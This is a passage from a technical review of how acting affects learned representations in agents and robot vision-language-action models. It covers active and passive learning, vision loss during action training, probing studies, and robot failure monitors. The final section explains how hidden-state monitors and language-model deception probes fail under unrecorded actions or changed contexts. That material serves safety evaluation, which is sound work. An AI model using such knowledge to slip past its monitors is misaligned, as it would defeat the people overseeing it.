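- Training the passive agent more on the same data made it worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.
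- The gap shrank greatly, and closed in some games, when the passive agent learned to copy the active network's value estimates for every action. These estimates told it about actions that the recordings rarely showed.

Passive training can destroy a skill that an agent already has. In a "forked" version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, while the copy continued to train on the original's games. The copy therefore started with data from a policy identical to its own, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

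One possible cause is that DQN trains partly on its own estimates, which can amplify errors. To rule this out, the researchers trained the copy only to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions became accurate for the original's usual actions but were wrong for unusual ones, so its performance still collapsed.

In the tandem design, control helps only because the active agent's mistakes affect the data both agents learn from, and the passive agent makes different mistakes. The two networks start with different random weights. If they started with the same weights, identical updates would keep them identical, and the passive agent would play as well as the active one.

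### What recordings need to contain

A world model might be less vulnerable to this problem, because what happens after an action doesn't depend on who takes it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with DreamerV3, which learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions. They used 31 tasks, including simulated walking, robot manipulation and simple games. A tandem agent received the active agent's data in the original order, and a passive agent could draw on all of it from the start.

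The passive and tandem agents often did worse than the active agent, although passive agents sometimes learned faster at first. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Places on the active agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy can learn to exploit errors in its world model, such as a shortcut that doesn't exist. When an active agent tries the shortcut, it collects data that correct the error. A watcher doesn't collect these data, so it keeps the error and ends up in unfamiliar places, where its predictions are even worse.

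Better recordings reduced the gap. When the active agent collected data by seeking out situations where its models' predictions differed, passive agents generally outperformed it, and in some tasks they matched an active agent that had trained on the task itself. Exploration alone was not enough for harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using only camera images, because much of the data was irrelevant. Mixing exploration with work on the task did better. By contrast, passive agents did even worse when they learned only from the second half of the active agent's experience, which resembles the expert demonstrations that people often use to train robots.

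Adding 10% self-generated data was also enough for the passive agent to match the active agent's performance in many tasks. In another version, a passive agent collected its own data only when its prediction error on its own routes was more than 1.35 times its error on the recordings. It achieved similar performance with an average of 5.67% self-generated data.

Hoffmann and Patni argue that learning is bound to be inefficient if a robot can't try actions and see the consequences for itself. These results support this claim when the recordings show only skilled behaviour. But another agent's exploration can replace much of a learner's own, so watching can be enough if the agent being watched also tries things that don't work.

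### Looking around after training

A trained agent may still need to act in order to perceive, since a camera shows only part of a building at a time. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, multimodal language models explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects. They could turn, move to an object they could see, and look, for up to 20 steps. They then answered questions about the layout, such as the direction from one object to another. In the passive version, a simple program explored the rooms and the models received its observations. The researchers ran both versions with images and with text descriptions:

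| Model | Images: program explores | Images: model explores | Text: program explores | Text: model explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 46.0% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1% | 29.6% | 73.6% | 65.9% |

The models did worse when they had to explore for themselves, largely because they explored badly. GPT-5.2 tended to go to each new door before it had finished looking around the room, and often stopped exploring too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned a room before moving on, and its scores fell less. With images, the program needed about nine steps to see everything, while GPT-5.2 took 17.2 on average and Gemini 3 Pro took 13.6. Exploring doesn't have to be a handicap, since three people who explored five of the image-based scenes for themselves scored 96.4%.

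Unlike in the tandem experiments, the passive models in this comparison did not receive the views that the active models had collected. To test whether anything besides the choice of views matters, researchers could give a model's exploration record to a fresh copy of the same model. If a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 also scored 46% on the images, the choice of views would explain the whole gap.

In *Thinking in 360°* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the small model Gemma-3-4B-it searched better when it could look around than when it was shown the whole scene. The task was to find an object or the right way to walk in places such as stations and shopping centres. In the active version, the model saw a normal, narrow view and could turn its head. In the passive version, it received the entire 360-degree panorama. Yu and colleagues suggest that the active version worked better partly because a flattened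 panorama is distorted in ways that conflict with the images the model was trained on. The active model still succeeded in only 17.1% of object searches and 14.4% of path searches.

The two results are opposite because passivity meant something different in each. The models exploring rooms were compared with a program that collected ordinary views efficiently. The model searching a panorama had no such comparison, and turning its head gave it clearer images than the passive version received. The tasks also differ, since a model exploring several rooms must combine views from different places, whereas a model searching a panorama stays in one spot and can stop once it finds the target. A fairer test of the panorama task would give the passive model undistorted views covering the whole circle.

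Neither result shows that acting is generally better or worse for perception. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap grew with the number of rooms, so it also depends on how hard the building is to explore. For GPT-5.2 with images, the gap was 7.8 percentage points with two rooms and 12.3 with four. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may explore more efficiently.

### Performance is not representation

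Most of these experiments compare how well agents perform, but two agents can represent a scene the same way and still act differently. The kittens' tests have this limitation too, since a passive kitten might have seen the drop without having learned to step away from it.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen in a machine. At every step of training, they gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model. The world model is the part of DreamerV3 that turns observations into the internal code the policy uses, so both policies received the same code for the same observations. The tandem agent still controlled a four-legged robot significantly worse than the active agent did, although it did almost as well with a one-legged hopper. For the four-legged robot, at least part of the gap must have come from how the policy learned to use the code.

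Ostrovski and colleagues found that a passive agent matched the active one if it shared the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last. One possible explanation is that passive agents normally learn worse representations. Another, which Ostrovski and colleagues favour, is that sharing layers gives the passive network less freedom to make large errors in its estimates for untried actions. To separate these possibilities, researchers could freeze the passive agent's first four layers and let it train a new output layer through its own play. If it then matched the active agent, the representation it had learned passively would have been good enough.

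A fuller experiment would compare the hidden states of active and passive learners that receive the same data. Psychologists call such learners "yoked". Our wheeled robot could serve as the active learner:

1. The robot drives through simulated buildings and learns to predict its next camera image. It steers towards places where its predictions have been poor, so its data follow its own mistakes.
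2. Two passive networks with different starting weights learn to make the same predictions from the robot's recordings, in the same order and with its actions included.
3. Another two passive networks receive the same images without the actions, like the passive kitten.
4. After training, the researchers replay new recordings through all five networks and save their hidden states.
5. They repeat all this with at least ten active robots, treating each robot and its four watchers as one observation.

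The networks that receive actions should use them only after the hidden state, in the final part that makes the prediction. All five hidden states would then depend on images alone, so any differences would come from training. The new recordings should include places that the active robot rarely visited, because watchers tend to make errors there.

Networks with different starting weights will differ somewhat even if they have the same training, so the difference between the two passive networks that know the actions serves as a baseline. Researchers can use representational similarity analysis to tabulate how similarly each network represents each pair of situations, then correlate the tables to measure how well two networks agree. Suppose the two passive networks' tables have a correlation of 0.8. If the active network's table also has a correlation of 0.8 with each of theirs, control made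 no detectable difference to how the networks group situations. If the correlation is only 0.6, control changed the representation. Comparing networks that were and weren't given the actions during training would show the effect of knowing the movement.

Different representations can still be equally useful, so researchers could freeze each network, add a new output layer, and train that layer while the robot practises driving to a goal. They could also train probes to estimate the distance to a door from each network's hidden state. If the passive networks did as well as the active one on both tests, watching would have been enough to learn what the robot needs for this task.

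## What does learning to act do to vision in robot foundation models?

Most large robot policies are networks trained to reproduce movements recorded while people steered robots through tasks such as putting a cup on a plate. The network has usually learned about pictures and words from the web beforehand, so researchers can compare its vision before and after it learns to act. Action training can almost wipe out its ability to answer questions about pictures. The loss of visual information inside the network seems smaller, and it is unclear whether that loss depends on which visual differences matter for the robot's actions.

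### From answering questions to moving an arm

A vision-language model (VLM) takes text and an image divided into patches, and outputs text. Developers turn a VLM into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it to output movements from camera images and an instruction such as "open the door". *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes three training stages: pretraining on web data, imitation of recorded movements, and optional further training.

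Some VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, output movements by using a small set of rare vocabulary entries as "action tokens" (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). This is one of the two main ways VLAs output movements. Training raises the probability of the tokens that match the demonstrator's movement.

Others, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, have an action expert, a further transformer that reads the VLM's hidden states. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how it learns by a method called flow matching. Training mixes the demonstrated movement x₁ with random noise x₀, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

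xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The expert receives this mixture and must predict the difference x₁ − x₀. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 8 mm to the right and the noise is −2 mm, an equal mixture is 3 mm and the correct output is 10 mm. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small fraction of the predicted difference until it arrives at a movement.

Both methods penalise only wrong movements, so they do nothing to protect what the network knew about pictures.

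The design of these models also limits which kinds of action-dependence they can show. OpenVLA receives only the current image and instruction, so its previous action can't change its response to the same input. In GR00T N1.7, the action expert uses the VLM's output but sends nothing back, so the movement it is generating can't change how the VLM represents the image. But learning to act could still permanently change either model's visual representations, and could lead the model to group images by the movement they require.

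### Losing the answers

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B on robot recordings alone reduced its score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Guessing would score about 50%, so an inability to see the pictures can't explain this result. The model had probably stopped giving yes-or-no answers. Mixing the robot data with an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline.

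Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, tracked a small VLM's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects, their attributes and their positions. With standard imitation training, the model lost 94% of its accuracy within 10,000 steps. They then added two training objectives. The first, anchoring, penalises the average squared difference between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original VLM given the same input, at every layer. The second requires the model to name the direction of the demonstrated movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same image. With both objectives, the model kept about 65% of its original accuracy.

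It also became a better policy. LIBERO-PRO is a simulated test that rewords the instructions, swaps objects or moves them:

| Training | Success on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|
| VLM frozen, only the action part trained | 43.1% |
| Standard imitation | 61.0% |
| Imitation and direction words | 65.9% |
| Imitation and anchoring | 68.1% |
| All three | 71.9% |

The frozen VLM answers questions as well as before, but it produces the worst policy. Control therefore seems to require some change in the network's features, though not one that removes most of its ability to answer questions. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tested whether the vision component changes only to adapt from photographs to simulated images. Training it on control-related data from real images greatly improved performance, so the features that suit question answering seem to differ from those that suit control.

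Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, offer more evidence that acting does not require this loss. On VQAv2, another set of picture questions, the VLM PaliGemma scored 53.8%, while π0.5, which is built from it, scored 8.2%. They split the difference between the two networks' weights into many components and learned how much of each to keep. The merged network scored 48.7% on VQAv2, and its success rates on three groups of robot tasks stayed within three percentage points of π0.5's. This doesn't show that π0.5 still held the lost knowledge, because merging partly restored PaliGemma's original weights.

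*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* calls the evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training thin, and cites Knowledge Insulation as the clearest controlled result. This method stops the action expert's errors from changing the VLM, while also training the VLM on pictures and text. But when Dalal and colleagues reimplemented it on their small model, it scored only 48.5% on LIBERO-PRO, below standard imitation. Its benefits may therefore depend on model size or implementation details.

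### What the network still represents

A model that stops answering correctly may still hold the information. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a different prompt or brief retraining can sometimes restore a lost ability, so a single accuracy score can't show whether the knowledge was erased or is still in the model.

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's visual features to classify photographs into 100 categories. The probe's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.5% after they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 demonstrations. This is a small loss, but OpenVLA had already been through large-scale action training, and the comparison doesn't show how that earlier training affected the features.

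They compared OpenVLA with its original VLM on a task in which several boards show different symbols. The VLM had to say where the named board was, and OpenVLA had to put a carrot on it:

| Boards show | Original VLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
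| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |

The VLM could answer "left", "center" or "right". If this means there were three boards, placing the carrot at random would succeed about a third of the time, and OpenVLA did no better than that with five of the eight kinds of symbol. It evidently didn't connect a word such as "sunny" to the correct board when it acted. But the test measured only where the carrot went, so OpenVLA might still have represented the boards differently.

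Kachaev and colleagues also asked the models whether they could see a cup, a bottle or a knife, and plotted the hidden states for the object's name in two dimensions. The points for the three objects formed separate groups in the original VLM but overlapped in OpenVLA. Since these hidden states belong to a word in the question, the overlap may reflect a change in how the network handles language as much as a change in vision. The attention maps, which show how strongly the network uses each part of the image, were diffuse in OpenVLA and centred on the named object in Qwen2.5-VL. But OpenVLA was not built from Qwen2.5-VL, so action training may not have caused that difference.

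*From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) makes a cleaner, layer-by-layer comparison between a VLM and the VLA trained from it, since the two networks are identical before action training. Probes could read depth (how far away things are) increasingly well through the VLM's final layers, but their performance collapsed over the same layers of the VLA. Those layers may need only the movement that the network has already computed from depth, which would explain why depth becomes harder to read there even though it is useful for reaching.

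Häon and colleagues looked at the network's weights. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, and the vocabulary entries that this vector promotes suggest its meaning. They sampled ten of these vectors per layer from π0 and from PaliGemma, and checked whether at least 4 of each vector's top 30 entries followed a common pattern. They found patterns at similar rates in both models. They estimate that action training rewired fewer than 25% of these neurons to predict actions. However, a neuron's vector can still promote "red" even if red objects no longer activate the neuron.

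Ordinary success rates can hide a loss of this kind. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked π0 as it learned the LIBERO tasks. At each checkpoint, they trained a small network to match π0's hidden states to the right instructions, then tested the network on new tasks. Its accuracy started at 62.74%, dropped sharply, partly recovered, and fell again. π0's success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout training, but its success on LIBERO-PRO rose and then fell. Ranking the checkpoints by LIBERO-PRO success gave nearly the same order as ranking them by matching accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.943). This correlation is based on only six checkpoints, so it is weak evidence that one caused the other.

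### Forgetting or grouping by action?

A network trained to act might lose visual information because its actions don't depend on it. *FIBERTUNE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of internal representations that lead to the same action an "action fiber". If our robot drives past red and blue doors in the same way, its representations of the two doors can lie on the same fiber, and imitation training does not directly preserve the difference between them. This extends the earlier argument about output layers to the visual representations in the middle of the network.

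FiberTune tries to protect these differences. During training, a linear probe estimates which directions in the visual representation predict the action. The method removes those directions and encourages what remains to resemble the features of a frozen vision model and to vary in many directions. Lin and colleagues measured the second property by the effective rank. If λ is the variance along each direction, this is

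(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Effective rank measures how many directions the variance is spread across. It is 10 when ten directions have equal variance and about 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. In four comparisons on π0.5, the effective rank was between 4 and 9 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 44 and 79 with FiberTune. FiberTune directly rewards spreading out the variance, so its higher rank mostly shows that the training worked as intended. The figures also compare two ways of fine-tuning, so they don't show how much ordinary fine-tuning had reduced the rank.

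The robot results are modest. In simulation, π0.5 completed all five tasks in a sequence 72.1% of the time, up from 61.4%. On a real arm, success at moving coloured blocks rose from 93 to 100 out of 128 trials. For green blocks, which were absent from training, it rose from 15 to 20 out of 32. Either real-arm difference could easily be due to chance.

Forgetting could produce the same loss, because training on a narrow set of images can damage what a network learned earlier, whether it outputs movements or captions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that VLAs don't inevitably forget when they learn one set of tasks after another. But a model could still perform its old robot tasks after losing visual knowledge that those tasks don't require.

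OpenVLA's results with the boards fit both explanations. Robots often need colour to identify which object to pick up, so grouping by action would preserve it. But colour also appears in every robot recording, while weather icons rarely do, so colour would also survive forgetting. An experiment by Dalal and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They trained a robot to pick up a green mug, and when they asked for a pink one, it still picked up the green mug in 90% of trials. They conclude that training had erased the network's understanding of colour. But the instruction had always been the same during training, so the policy might have learned to ignore it while still representing both colours.

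A better control would keep the images the same and change which visual difference matters for action. Suppose every door has a coloured panel with a shape on it:

1. One copy of a VLM learns from recordings in which the robot pushes red doors and drives past blue ones, whatever the shape.
2. Another copy learns from the same images, but the robot pushes doors with circles and drives past those with squares.
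3. A third copy learns to answer "red" or "blue" in words, with no actions.
4. Researchers train probes for colour and shape at every layer, before and after training.

If both probes fall from 95% to 80% in both action-trained copies, the cause is forgetting. If the first copy keeps colour at 93% but drops to 70% on shape, and the second keeps shape but loses colour, then what survives depends on what the action requires. The third copy shows whether this effect is specific to action. If it also keeps colour and loses shape, any task that uses colour would have the same effect. Either way, the result would show how the network groups its inputs, but not whether its representation of a door changes with its last action.

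### Does OpenVLA represent what its actions will do?

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for information about how a scene will change. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO. At each moment, they averaged the scene's embeddings (the numbers that enter the transformer) into a single vector *e*, and calculated how it changed over the next *K* steps:

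Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

They then trained probes to predict this change from the network's activations at four depths, sometimes with *e* added, and compared them with probes that received only *e*. The probes that received activations predicted better for every group of tasks and every horizon. The best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for the next step and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty steps ahead. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model.

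A simpler explanation is that the probe learns the effect of turning from its own training data, even if the network contains no information about it. Suppose our robot is about to turn left, which will shift the door to the right in its image. Its network must contain the command "turn left" somewhere. A probe trained on many recordings can learn that this command goes with a shift to the right, and will then beat a probe that sees only the current image. Under a fixed policy this also works over thirty steps, because the scene and the instruction largely determine the whole movement.

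The baseline is also at a disadvantage because it encodes the scene but not the instruction, and because averaging over patches discards much of the information about where things are. Molinari and colleagues averaged the activations too, but only after the network had combined the patches with one another and with the instruction.

The best predictions came from early and middle layers. Häon and colleagues found neurons that promote action tokens in every layer of OpenVLA, so the command may be present even in these layers, where we might not expect it. OpenVLA's training also never required it to predict the next image. The model learned by imitation, and its training never included the results of its own actions, although Molinari and colleagues describe that training as a form of reinforcement learning.

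Adding the executed action and the instruction to the baseline would be an easy first check. If the activations no longer had an advantage, the simple explanation would be enough. A more decisive test would force the robot to take actions it did not choose:

1. Save the simulator's state in front of a door, and record the network's activations once.
2. From that state, make the robot perform ten different movements, including some that the policy would never choose there, and record the result of each.
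3. Train one predictor on the activations and the forced movement. Train another on the original VLM's activations and the same movement.
4. Compare the two on new scenes.

Both predictors receive the movement and the instruction as inputs, so decoding the robot's choice doesn't help either one. If OpenVLA's activations give better predictions than those of a network that never learned to act, particularly for movements that the policy avoids, action training has added information about the effects of movements. If they don't, OpenVLA may still represent the scene well, but no better than the other network for predicting those effects.

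### Information the robot doesn't use

A network may contain a fact about the scene or the task without using it to choose its movements. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) proposes a way to find where such information is lost before it reaches the action. It compares the score of the best probe in the action expert with that of the best probe in the VLM, after subtracting chance from both.

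In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs and one policy without language in more than 420,000 trials. In every VLA, a linear probe identified the category of prompt the robot had received, such as a correct instruction or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. This is unsurprising because the prompt is part of the input, but the robots often acted as if it made no difference. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

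The models use language to some extent, mainly when the scene doesn't make the goal clear. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96% on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, but from 98% to 12% on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals.

Grant and colleagues also overwrote hidden states in part of π0.5's action expert during one task with states recorded during another. The model's movements were then closer to those of the other task 99.6% of the time, excluding steps where the two were about equally close. The figure was only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm running π0.5, they moved an object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. With the copied states, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

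They conclude that the models store movements tied to fixed positions in space. However, they overwrote two of the last layers in an 18-layer action expert with states copied from the old movement, at every step and for every action token. These layers have to carry the command, so copying their states nearly replays the old movement. The arm would then reach for the old position whatever the rest of the network represented. Without the copied states, the arm went to the object's new position, so its normal behaviour depended on visual input.

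Other evidence does suggest that VLAs memorise positions. Several of the models Dalal and colleagues tested never succeeded on the LIBERO-PRO tasks that move the objects, and even their own method succeeded only 22.6% of the time.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues shows that averaging over tokens can discard information a model needs to act. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of features, and put the rebuilt states back into the models. Rebuilding each action token separately kept success at about 80% in both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Rebuilding only the average over tokens reduced success to 3% in π0.5 and 7% in OpenVLA-OFT, even though π0.5's average could be rebuilt with an R² above 0.95. That average had lost the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

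SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 worked about equally well with or without averaging, and X-VLA worked better with it. When the researchers changed how they reinserted the rebuilt states, the damage disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT too. So averaging doesn't always destroy the information the action needs, but a high R² on averaged states doesn't guarantee that this information has survived. Molinari and colleagues averaged over image patches rather than action tokens, so their probes may have missed different things.

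### Words that change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi studied which words in an instruction affect the movement. They changed the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, for example by replacing words with synonyms, swapping "left" for "right", or naming an object that was not in the scene. They then estimated how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the resulting error. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the movement but hardly changed the overall pattern of similarity among the network's hidden states. A measure of overall similarity could therefore miss a small internal change that has a large effect on what the robot does.

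Naming an absent object had almost the same effect on GR00T N1.7 as using a synonym, so the object's presence seemed to make little difference to the model. However, the researchers scored all movements against the original demonstration, so the results show that a word influenced the movement, but not that the model understood it.

The estimates also depended on the method. A quick approximation agreed closely with directly swapping hidden states in GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946), but not in π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the approximation gave effects in the opposite direction.

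Häon and colleagues intervened on concepts inside the model instead of on its instructions. They selected neurons in OpenVLA that promote words related to "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a fixed level while the robot worked. The "fast" neurons produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" ones. Activating neurons related to "up" affected movement much more in the later half of the network than in the earlier half.

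This is good evidence that concepts from web training can influence how a robot moves. It is weaker evidence about perception, because "fast" describes the movement itself. To test a visual concept, researchers could use neurons related to "near" in the braking test described earlier.

### Robot models in late 2026

These studies use only models with public weights, including some recent ones such as π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The earlier analyses that Grant and colleagues review also cover open models, such as OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.5. Outside researchers can't record the hidden states of a closed model such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, so the published findings may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

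*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a November survey, compares VLAs with a newer design, world-action models, which start from video generators instead of VLMs. World-action models learn to predict future observations as well as actions. Some can predict the result of a given action or infer which action connects two images, depending on which inputs researchers hide.

A model like this would make part of the forced-action test much easier. Researchers could give it the same image of a door with "drive forward" and then with "turn left", and compare its predictions with what happens when a robot takes each action. Different predictions would show that the model uses the action, but not that the action changes how it represents the door in the current image. Researchers would still need cross-action decoding to test that.

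## What does action-dependence change for evaluation and oversight?

A monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's policy and raises an alarm, for example when a person is nearby or the task is about to fail. Some monitors are probes on the robot's hidden state, and developers usually fit them on recorded runs. If the way the hidden state represents "person nearby" changes with the robot's actions, such a monitor can score well on the recordings and then fail during a manoeuvre that wasn't recorded.

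In published studies, robot monitors often perform worse on new tasks. None of these studies compares the same scene under different actions, so we can't tell from them how often a change of action causes the drop.

### A failure inside a good average

Suppose our robot has a monitor for people nearby, with these invented results:

| Robot's action | Share of time | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 moments |
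|---|---|---|---|
| Driving forward | 90% | 95% | 45 |
| Reversing | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Both | 100% | 91.5% | 85 |

Nearly half of the errors happen during the 10% of the time spent reversing, yet the overall accuracy still looks respectable at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If the test recordings contain no reversing, the developers see 95% accuracy and no sign of a problem.

Accuracy can also mislead when people are rarely nearby. If people are nearby 5% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate, so developers should count missed people and false alarms separately for each action.

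The drop during reversing is dangerous whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the camera can't see behind the robot, no probe will help. If the camera image is good enough but the network encodes people differently while reversing, adding recordings of reversing to the monitor's training data might fix it. Cross-action decoding on matched states can distinguish the two cases.

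### Failure detectors on new tasks

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that computes a failure score from the last layer of a VLA and learns from the VLA's successful and failed runs. The usual measure of such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, retested this detector using only the first quarter of each run, when a warning is most useful. They compared it with their own detector, ActProbe, which doesn't use the hidden state. ActProbe uses the size of the robot's planned movements and how much each new plan disagrees with the last one, along with the elapsed time and the task description. These are averages over four combinations of policy and simulator, which differ between the two papers:

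| Detector | Part of the run | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | all | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, retested | first quarter | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ActProbe | first quarter | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The simpler version of SAFE adds up its scores across steps, so its whole-run results may partly reflect failed runs lasting longer. In the first quarter of a run, its performance dropped much more on new tasks than ActProbe's did. Huang and colleagues suggest that hidden states mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which leads small detectors to overfit their training tasks.

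Some results were also broken down by kind of task, which comes closer to a breakdown by action. With GR00T, SAFE scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on four kinds of task but only 0.40 on tasks that involved closing something. The kinds of task also differ in the objects involved, so the closing movement may not be the reason for the lower score.

Both detectors did badly when switched from a simulated arm to a real humanoid robot. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 trials and SAFE in 5, while a coin toss would average 12. Either the new body or the move from simulation to reality could explain this.

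A monitor can also fail on familiar tasks if the images change. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) fitted a probe on runs where a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. The probe's AUROC for identifying steps shortly before a failure was 0.97 on such runs, but 0.69 when the image jittered instead. Even the 0.97 is probably optimistic, because the training and test runs began from the same states.

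A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren's probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. They set the threshold so that 5% of steps in undisturbed runs exceeded it, which makes several warnings likely in a long run. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 undisturbed runs.

### From demonstrations to the robot's own runs

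*Progress Probes P²* offers the most direct evidence that a probe can transfer from recorded to live behaviour. Its probe learns from successful demonstrations to predict what share of the task remains. During a live run, the monitor compares this prediction with the schedule:

score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here *t* is the elapsed time and μ is the average length of a demonstration. If demonstrations last 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe still outputs 0.7, the score is 0.45. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

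The probe separated moments after a failure from normal ones in π0.5's own runs, with an AUROC of 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on a real arm. It did about as well on tasks left out of the probe's training (0.79 and 0.81), although π0.5 itself had trained on those tasks.

The score rises with time even if the probe's output stays the same, so elapsed time explains part of the result, but not all of it. In a comparison of whole simulated runs, the same method scored 0.93 with π0.5's hidden states and only 0.61 with those of another model. It scored 0.88 with PaliGemma, π0.5's original VLM, so learning to act seems to have made the signal somewhat clearer. However, progress is closely tied to the robot's usual sequence of movements, so a probe for detecting nearby people might not transfer as well.

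*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also used recordings to build a monitor for live runs. The monitor raises an alarm if the last layer's hidden state is far from its usual range in the training data, or if successive plans repeatedly conflict. In six real tasks, the plan check worked well when the robot moved jerkily, and the hidden-state check worked well when it kept repeating a failed attempt. An unfamiliar manoeuvre would probably cause a monitor like this to raise a false alarm rather than miss a danger, because the hidden state would be unusual even if nothing was wrong.

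The clearest example of a probe reversing between contexts comes from language models, not embodied agents. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes that predict whether an answer is true. If a model always complies with a request for the truth, the true answer is also the one it is supposed to give, so the training labels can't distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other. Two probes were perfect in this context, but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 when the prompt presented the user as a rival. The first probe ranked nearly every pair of true and false answers backwards.

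A robot's monitor could have the same problem. If the robot brakes for people in every recording, a probe for "person nearby" may instead detect "about to brake". It would then miss a person when the robot fails to brake for them. To prevent this, the recordings need to include people the robot doesn't brake for, such as people behind a barrier, and cases where it brakes for other reasons.

Some transfer failures are easy to fix. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also about a language model, restricted deception probes to a few of the main directions in their training data. On three new datasets, the restricted probes did nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets.

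### What recordings leave out

Recordings may not contain the failure that a monitor most needs to catch. Cowling (2026, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*) trained four kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket and compared their errors on demonstrations held out from training with their results in 930 runs on a real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations couldn't reveal this problem because the person steering the arm always moved it.

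Two of the policies allow a fair comparison, because Cowling measured their errors over the same number of future steps. With 200 demonstrations, the results were:

| Policy | Error on recordings | Success, all runs | Success once the arm moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.98 | 38% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 5.11 | 73% | 73% |

The recordings correctly suggested that the two policies were about equally good once they got going, but missed that SmolVLA often didn't start.

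Research on self-driving cars has found a similar gap. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between a model's squared error on recordings and its success when it controls the car, though other error measures correlated more strongly with success (above 0.6). According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), researchers at Waymo found a regular relationship between performance on recordings and performance when driving within one family of models, but it did not hold across different designs.

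These studies evaluate policies, but the same gaps affect a monitor that developers test only on recordings. A live monitor also changes what happens next. If a false alarm stops our robot halfway through a doorway, the monitor then has to work in a situation that may never appear in the recordings.

### A reporting standard

Developers who rely on a hidden-state monitor should report five results:

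1. **Misses and false alarms for each action.** This needs almost no extra computing, but it does need enough runs containing rare actions. To measure an accuracy of 60% to within ten percentage points, developers need about 92 independent runs that include reversing.
2. **Performance on an action left out of training.** Developers refit the monitor once for each action they leave out, which is quick for a linear probe. The monitor they deploy should still train on every action.
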